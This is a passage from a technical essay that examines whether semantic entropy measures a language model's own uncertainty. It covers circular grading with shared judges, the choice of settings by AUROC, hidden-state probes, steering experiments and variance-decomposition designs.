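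If the same tests both group and grade the programs, two programs that pass always end up in the same cluster, because both give the expected output on every test input. This rules out the strict error in the example about dates, but the lenient error remains. Suppose that on each of 1,000 problems, half of a model's programs are right and the other half fail only when the input is an empty list. On 500 of the problems, the tests include an empty list, so semantic entropy is 0.69 and half the programs fail. On the rest, all the programs give the same outputs on the tests, so the entropy is zero and every program passes.

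These are the same numbers as in the example about dates, so the AUROC is again 0.83. With complete tests throughout, every problem would score 0.69 and the AUROC would be 0.5. Separate tests for grouping and grading would help only if they didn't miss the same inputs, and an obscure case is easy to leave out of both. Grouping by tests can also still depend on a language model, if one wrote the tests. Wei and colleagues mention earlier work that grouped programs this way and warn that such tests may not capture what the program is supposed to do.

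Even so, using the same tests to group and grade answers doesn't guarantee a good result. Wei and colleagues generated six programs for each of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and grouped them using the benchmark's private tests. Among the problems on which at least three programs were wrong, at least five of the six behaved identically on 31% for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With five or six programs in one cluster, discrete semantic entropy is at most 0.45 nats, out of a possible 1.79, so the score is low although most of the programs are wrong. If the private tests were also used to grade the programs, as is usual for such benchmarks, semantic entropy did badly on these problems even though grouping and grading relied on the same tests.

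Their remedy is to pool programs from several language models. With three programs from each of the two models, the share of problems with such a dominant cluster fell to 6%. The pool's entropy equals the average of the models' entropies plus a term for how much the models disagree. If each model always writes the same wrong program, but the two models' programs differ, each model has an entropy of zero and the pool has an entropy of 0.69. Wei and colleagues report that the pooled score tracks correctness better than a single model's score. This improvement is not evidence that the score describes either model's uncertainty, because the added information comes from comparing the models.

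Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks with exact grading, and used unit tests on a set of Python problems. Methods that did well on question answering didn't necessarily do well on these problems, and simple scores were often competitive. A high AUROC on trivia is therefore weak evidence that semantic entropy will find errors elsewhere, even if the grading was sound.

### Choosing settings because they give a high AUROC

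Researchers can also make a result partly circular before they grade the final test, if they choose the temperature or the judge because it gives a high AUROC and then cite the AUROC as evidence that semantic entropy works.

Part of the problem is chance, which also inflates the scores of the best temperatures that Cecere and colleagues picked on their test questions. With 400 questions per dataset, as in the 2024 study, and a third of the answers wrong, the best of ten equally good settings could score up to about 0.04 too high. The excess is smaller in practice because settings tested on the same questions have partly correlated chance errors.

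Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model that groups the answers on one set of questions and testing it on another. Farquhar and colleagues set aside 400 training questions per dataset, and they chose DeBERTa for the biographies because it gave a higher AUROC on training data.

Testing on held-out questions doesn't remove a bias in the grader. Suppose the model never makes a mistake, but the grader is strict on half the questions. A clustering judge that always puts the year and the full date in the same cluster gives every question a semantic entropy of zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. A judge that shares the grader's strictness gives 0.83. Anyone who picks the judge by AUROC will therefore pick the one that makes mistakes. That judge will also score higher on new questions, because the grader makes the same mistakes on them.

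Researchers can also choose the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this choice could matter by picking the most favourable grader for each of fourteen uncertainty scores. The table shows how often four of the scores ranked among the top three.

| | Average of several language-model graders | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy with length normalisation | 56% | 67% |
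| Probability of the answer's least likely token | 12.5% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

With a suitable grader, the number of words in an answer ranks among the best uncertainty scores more than half the time, even though it isn't a plausible measure of what a model is unsure of. Semantic entropy's ranking depends less on the grader when the entropy is length-normalised, perhaps partly because it has less room to improve.

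Choosing settings by AUROC is reasonable for someone building a system that refuses doubtful questions, as long as the grades are good. It is more of a problem for the view that semantic entropy measures an uncertainty the model has. If a researcher picks the temperature at which semantic entropy best predicts errors, the high AUROC shows that the search succeeded, but not that this temperature reveals the model's uncertainty better than the others.

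### What the remedies leave open

The most direct way to measure the effect of a shared judge is to let two language models, A and B, each do both jobs in every combination. Write $\text{AUROC}_{AB}$ for the result when A groups and B grades. Then

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{AA} + \text{AUROC}_{BB} - \text{AUROC}_{AB} - \text{AUROC}_{BA}}{2}$$

estimates how much is due to sharing. If A is simply a better judge or a better grader than B, the advantage appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and roughly cancels. For the model that never makes a mistake, with A and B strict on unrelated questions, the result is 0.33. The comparison is cheap because it needs no new answers from the model under study. But it can't detect a mistake that A and B both make, such as merging G12C with G12D.

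Averaging over several graders has the same limitation. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute the AUROC separately with each of several language models and prompts and average the results. With a single grader, the AUROC can vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Four graders cut this by about half, and using more than ten adds little. Averaging steadies the result but doesn't correct an error that all the graders share. COLLIE tasks, for example, ask for text that meets constraints such as particular words or lengths, so two correct texts can mean quite different things. Language-model graders tended to compare the text with the reference anyway, and only the largest ones, with an adapted prompt, produced a ranking of the uncertainty scores similar to that from exact grading.

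Human labels remove the link between the grader and the clustering judge, but they are expensive. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small number of labels is enough to tell good graders from bad ones. With 100 labels, however, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to reliably detect an inflation of 0.03.

Rechecking grades is more efficient when it targets the answers where shared errors would appear. In the example with 100 doubtful questions, a researcher who rechecked 100 answers at random would expect to find two or three wrong grades. If she rechecked 100 failed answers with high semantic entropy, she would expect about twelve. She would find none among failed answers with zero entropy. Such a difference between the two groups of failed answers would show that the grader's mistakes favour semantic entropy.

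People also have to decide what counts as the same answer. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on ambiguous questions. A second opinion or a written rule about dates can make the labels more consistent. But if researchers give the clustering judge the same rule, a high AUROC will depend partly on that rule.

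Pishehvar and colleagues suggest checking every uncertainty score against the difficulty of the question, a control that weakened their own result on synthetic arithmetic. On GSM8K, semantic entropy kept its advantage under this control. It did so again on a second sample of 150 problems, where its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.621 for difficulty.

A similar control could detect the effect of a shared judge. For each question, a researcher could write several acceptable forms of the right answer, such as the year and the full date, and have the clustering judge group them. The entropy of these clusters doesn't depend on the model under study. If it still predicts which of the model's answers are marked wrong, the judge and the grader may be strict on the same questions. Questions with many acceptable answers may also be harder, so the researcher would need human labels on some of them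 to rule out that explanation.

Uncertainty can also be estimated without a clustering judge. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, use the model's own token embeddings to group tokens with similar meanings. They generate a single answer and, at each step, add up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group as the chosen one and of tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows. Compared with the plain probability of the answer, this raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and by 0.03 to 0.06 on Natural Questions, across six models. The groups ignore context, so a word with two meanings can end up in the wrong one, and a score from a single answer is not semantic entropy. But since the method has no separate judge, the gain can't come from one that shares the grader's strictness.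 Adding up probabilities by meaning therefore seems to help even without a judge.

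## Whether anything inside the model corresponds to the score

Semantic entropy comes from text the model has already written, however carefully someone clusters and grades the answers. If the score estimates an uncertainty the model has, the network may contain a trace of that uncertainty before the model writes anything. Researchers look for such traces with probes.

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each hidden state $h$ has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from $h$. The usual kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

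$$P(\text{high} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training a probe doesn't change the language model. The probe should be simple, because a powerful one could compute the score instead of finding it in the hidden state. Even logistic regression can fit almost any labels if it has 4,097 parameters and only 2,000 training questions, so only its results on new questions count.

### Semantic entropy probes

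In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and stored the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at T = 1, with the same truncation as Farquhar and colleagues (2024), and computed the discrete score. They clustered short answers with DeBERTa and full sentences with GPT-3.5.

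The probe is trained on "high" and "low" labels, made by dividing the scores at the threshold that minimises the squared differences within each group. If five questions score 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 1.89 nats, the threshold falls between 0.33 and 1.61. The probe therefore learns to separate the two groups, and its success doesn't show that it can order the questions within either one.

They tested every layer at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer, and at the last token of the greedy answer. The short-answer experiments covered TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open, with Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

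The probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 when applied at the end of a short answer, generally doing better in later layers. They did only slightly worse when applied at the end of the question. With full-sentence answers from 70-billion-parameter models, the best layer was more often in the middle. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly help predict the next token, which in a long sentence often has little to do with the uncertain fact.

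The entropy probes were also used to predict wrong answers and compared with probes trained directly on correctness. On the dataset used for training, the two kinds did about equally well, with average AUROC differences between −0.02 and +0.03 depending on the model. On datasets the probes hadn't seen, the entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11. The entropy probes didn't match semantic entropy computed from ten samples, but they need the model to generate only one answer, or none.

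Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why semantic entropy probes do better than correctness probes on new datasets. The first is that "semantic entropy is an inherent property of the model", so it is easier to find in hidden states than correctness, which also depends on the world. In support, they found that probes predict entropy labels more accurately than correctness labels. The second is that correctness probes learn features of one dataset, such as a subject on which the model does badly, that don't help on others. The second explanation would account for the advantage even if semantic entropy weren't a property of the model.

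### Later tests on other models

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained entropy probes for the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The probes read the last token of the question. The table shows the AUROC for predicting wrong answers. PopQA includes questions about both famous and obscure things.

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
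|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy probe | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy from samples | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The probe comes close to the sampled score only on PopQA. Unlike Kossen and colleagues, Ji and colleagues counted refusals as non-errors, so their figures aren't a strict replication. The figures also measure error prediction, so a probe could in principle recover the entropy label better than they suggest. Still, a probe that scores 0.54 on NQ-Open has little practical use there.

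Some later results under the same name come from probes trained on a different target. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection methods, trains its "Semantic Entropy Probe" on labels that mark answers as correct or hallucinated. The training uses no semantic entropy scores, so the probe's performance doesn't show whether hidden states contain such a score.

### What reading the state before sampling establishes

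Probes applied to the hidden state at the end of the question provide the best internal evidence that semantic entropy is a property of the model. The model computes that state before any answer is sampled, so it doesn't depend on the temperature, the number of answers sampled or the strictness of the clustering judge. If a probe can predict from this state that the answers will vary, that information didn't come from the sampler or the judge.

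Once the prompt and the settings are fixed, the hidden states for the whole prompt determine the probability of every possible answer, and therefore the exact semantic entropy. They also determine the entropy of answers clustered by their first letter instead of by meaning. A successful probe shows further that a weighted sum of the numbers at one position recovers some of this information. At the last layer, a probe could do well just by detecting when the probabilities of the first answer token are spread out, because the hidden state there directly gives those probabilities.

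Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of why base models are well calibrated gives a further reason to expect an internal estimate. They prove that a small circuit could correct a model's overconfidence if the model already had a simple internal representation of how likely its answer is to have the most probable meaning. Good calibration is consistent with such a representation but doesn't prove that it exists. The theory also works with any rule for grouping answers, so it gives no reason to treat one clustering as the model's own.

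A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Ji and colleagues went beyond probing for a related quantity, how much an answer hedges. They averaged the hidden states for the questions with the most hedged answers, subtracted the average for the least hedged, and added the resulting direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. This made its answers hedge more, and subtracting the direction made them hedge less. The same experiment could test an entropy probe's direction by checking whether adding it makes the sampled answers disagree more.

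Such an experiment would need a control with random directions. Ji and colleagues used the hedging direction to reduce the rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 19.0%, but random directions of the same strength reduced it to 20.1%. The hedging direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where it reduced the rate from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random directions.

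### Difficulty, topic and the judge's habits

The hidden state doesn't depend on the sampling settings, but the labels used to train a probe do. The probe learns whatever features predict those labels, including features of the question that have little to do with the model's knowledge.

Kossen and colleagues found a case of this. Their probes for the smaller Llama 2 model did very well on BioASQ even in early layers, which they attribute to the many yes-no questions in that dataset. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, so their entropy tends to be low. Suppose yes-no questions make up 80% of the low-entropy group and 10% of the high-entropy group. A probe that detects only whether a question is yes-no would have an AUROC of 0.85.

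A probe could also predict a model's entropy from the topic alone if the model knows more about, for example, sports than business. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes a method for choosing the best layer for detecting errors, and reports that the chosen layer also encodes whether a news article is about world affairs, sports, business or science. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that error-detecting probes performed close to chance outside their training data, and suggests that they may rely on cues specific to a task or dataset. This shows that good results on a familiar dataset can be misleading, but it doesn't refute the better transfer that Kossen and colleagues report, because these probes were trained on labels for hallucinations, not entropy.

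A probe can also learn patterns that come from the clustering judge. If a strict judge puts the year and the full date in separate clusters, many questions beginning with "When" will get high scores, and a probe can learn to recognise those questions. If the judge tends to split long answers into separate clusters, a probe applied at the end of the greedy answer could also learn that long answers get high scores.

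To check for such spurious cues, Kossen and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 model a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. A probe trained only on questions without passages gave lower probabilities of high entropy when the passages were added. Without them, those probabilities had clustered around 0.9. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't respond only to topic, since the questions stayed the same. However, it might respond to the mere presence of a passage. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would test this, because the model's entropy should stay high.

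Difficulty is harder to rule out, because a model should be more uncertain about hard questions. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains entropy probes for a model that reads web search results, and derives its labels from sampled answers rather than the dataset's difficulty ratings. That is sensible, but a probe can still use difficulty to predict entropy if the two are correlated. A stronger control would be to train a second probe to predict the same model's entropy from another model's hidden states. If the second probe did equally well, the first would probably be detecting a property of the question. If it did worse, the difference would roughly measure what is particular to the model under study.

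### Probes for correctness on TruthfulQA

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to recognise right answers. They gave the model a question from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, together with one of the right or wrong answers the dataset supplies, and read the hidden state at the last token. They never divided a question's answers between the training and test sets. Across eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

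The probes were compared with semantic entropy computed from five answers sampled at T = 0.7 and clustered by DeBERTa. In the appendix, semantic entropy scored 0.58 and the probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. In the main results, which cover four models, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

Mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. With five samples, the lowest score above zero is 0.50 nats, which occurs when the samples split four to one. So at most about 12% of the scores for correct answers and 23% of those for incorrect ones were above zero, and at least two thirds of the comparisons that make up the AUROC must have been ties at zero. Using five samples at T = 0.7 makes ties more likely, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since Liu got only 0.511 on TruthfulQA.

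The probe and semantic entropy measure different things. The probe evaluates an answer that someone else supplied, while semantic entropy depends on the answers the model would write itself, so it can't distinguish two supplied answers to the same question. The supplied answers also differ from what the models typically write. When Cho and colleagues compared 200 generated answers with the reference answers, none matched exactly. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) likewise considers tests on paired answers too different from those used for semantic entropy probes to compare the two directly.

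The result does show that hidden states can contain information about truth that the spread of answers lacks. A model trained on many repetitions of a myth might repeat it every time and still process the true version differently. Whether semantic entropy misstates the model's uncertainty depends on what we mean by uncertainty. A score near zero is right if we mean how much the model's answers vary in meaning. If we mean how strongly its internal states favour one answer as true, the score may be wrong, but a correctness probe doesn't measure that either. The probe was trained on people's labels of which answers are wrong, so it may be detecting features typical of popular myths.

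Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, which suggests that they had learned something narrow. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five tuned models tested, so some internal features seem to be related to correctness across datasets. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%, while random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore slightly influences what the model writes.

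Cho and colleagues say that the probes' advantage disappears on ordinary questions, but the figures they give are for P(True), which asks the model whether an answer is true. On three ordinary datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier based on hidden states. They also report that probes trained on entropy labels failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a dataset where models consistently repeat their mistakes, even a perfect entropy probe should do this badly.

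### Training a probe at one setting and testing it at another

A researcher could check whether a probe has learned something beyond one set of labels by training it on scores from one combination of temperature and judge and testing it on scores from others. The hidden states at the end of the question would stay the same, so any drop in performance would come from the change in labels. If every setting measures the same uncertainty with some error, a probe trained on one setting should predict another setting's scores about as well as a probe trained on those scores.

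Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of question, all with one-token answers. On a sure question, the model gives one answer a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02. A divided question is like question A, with two answers at 0.6 and 0.4, and a scattered question is like question B, with one answer at 0.8 and ten at 0.02 each. The exact scores are:

| Question | T = 1 | Label | T = 0.5 | Label |
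|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.10 | Low | 0.00 | Low |
| Divided | 0.67 | High | 0.62 | High |
| Scattered | 0.96 | High | 0.05 | Low |

The labels follow the threshold rule of Kossen and colleagues. A perfect probe trained at T = 1 gives divided and scattered questions the same high output. When tested against the labels for T = 0.5, it ranks the divided questions above the sure ones but can't separate them from the scattered ones, so its AUROC is 0.75. A probe trained at T = 0.5 would score 1. Both probes read the model's hidden states correctly, but the T = 1 probe detects any spread among the answers, while the T = 0.5 probe detects a second answer that is nearly as likely as the main one.

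If the probe loses accuracy when the temperature changes, that would favour the settings-relative view over the model-property view. Changing the judge instead would show how much the probe depends on the judge. In both cases the researcher should also test the probe on fresh answers from the original setting, because labels based on ten random answers are noisy and some accuracy would be lost even if the setting stayed the same.

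Good transfer would be less conclusive, because a probe that had learned only which questions are hard might also transfer well to every temperature and judge. The control with another model's hidden states would still be necessary.

None of the probe studies above ran this test. Kossen and colleagues computed each label from ten answers sampled at T = 1. They used different judges for short and long answers, but they also changed the prompt and trained new probes, so their results don't show how changing the judge affects an existing probe.

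### Dividing the variance among questions and settings

A crossed design scores every question at every combination of temperature, number of samples and judge. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s for educational and psychological tests, divides the variance of such scores among its sources. Leaving out the number of samples for now, we can write the score of question $q$ at temperature $t$ with judge $j$ as

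$$SE_{qtj} = \mu + a_q + b_t + c_j + (ab)_{qt} + (ac)_{qj} + e_{qtj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $a_q$, $b_t$ and $c_j$ are the average effects of the question, the temperature and the judge. The terms $(ab)_{qt}$ and $(ac)_{qj}$ are the extra effects that a temperature and a judge have on a particular question, and $e_{qtj}$ is the remainder. Only terms that differ between questions can change the order of the questions. If a higher temperature raised every score by 0.2, only $b_t$ would change and the order would stay the same.

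For a small example, take the divided and the scattered question and add a question about a launch date, which the model answers with the year with probability 0.6 and with the full date with probability 0.4. For simplicity, treat each answer as one token. These are the exact scores:

| Question | T = 1, strict judge | T = 1, lenient judge | T = 0.5, strict judge | T = 0.5, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
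| Divided | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Scattered | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Launch date | 0.67 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |

The sum of the squared deviations from the overall average, 0.49, divides as follows:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Question | 14% |
| Temperature | 22% |
| Judge | 10% |
| Temperature's extra effect on particular questions | 35% |
| Judge's extra effect on particular questions | 19% |

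Only about a fifth of the variation that affects the order of the questions comes from the questions themselves. The rest arises because the temperature and the judge affect different questions' scores differently. The scores are exact, so none of the variation is measurement error.

I chose these three questions because their scores react strongly to the settings, and the shares depend heavily on which questions are included. Adding three easy questions that score zero at every setting raises the questions' share from 14% to 57%, although the settings affect the original three as much as before. A researcher reporting shares would therefore have to state which questions they cover, and ideally report the uncertain ones separately.

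With real samples, each combination of settings also needs several fresh batches of answers, so that random error isn't mistaken for an effect of the settings. The experiment should also vary the number of answers per batch, though this should matter little once every batch is large.

Even if differences between questions accounted for much of the variation in scores, that wouldn't show that the score describes the model, since hard questions may score high whichever model answers them. The design therefore needs several models. If two models both score 0.2 on one question and 1.0 on another, all the variation comes from the questions. If the second model instead scores 1.0 on the first question and 0.2 on the second, all the variation comes from the combination of model and question, which is where an uncertainty particular to a model should appear.

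Cecere and colleagues came closest to such a design by varying temperature, model and dataset together, and Liu clustered the same answers in two ways. Their published summaries don't show how the scores for individual questions change, but either study's raw scores might already be enough to estimate some of the shares.

### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske's comparison of traits and methods needs a measure of uncertainty that doesn't use sampled answers. A crossed design of sampling settings can't supply one. Suppose semantic entropy correlates at 0.5 with such a measure and at 0.7 with the average semantic entropy of other models on the same questions. Campbell and Fiske require the first correlation to be higher, so by their standard semantic entropy would mainly measure how difficult the questions are.

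A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict the sampled scores, so it can't serve as the second method. Agreement between the probe and the scores shows that the probe has learned its task. The second method would have to be one that isn't fitted to those scores, such as measuring how easily the model changes its answer when someone challenges it.

Ji and colleagues provide one comparison of this kind. They asked a larger Llama model to rate how much doubt each answer expressed, and correlated the average rating with semantic entropy:

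| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

These correlations are too uneven to show that both methods measure one underlying uncertainty. Refusals probably account for part of the disagreement, because a model that always declines to answer expresses a lot of doubt but has a semantic entropy near zero. The smaller model refused 43% of the PopQA questions and the larger one 14%. The two methods also use the same sampled answers, so they aren't independent.
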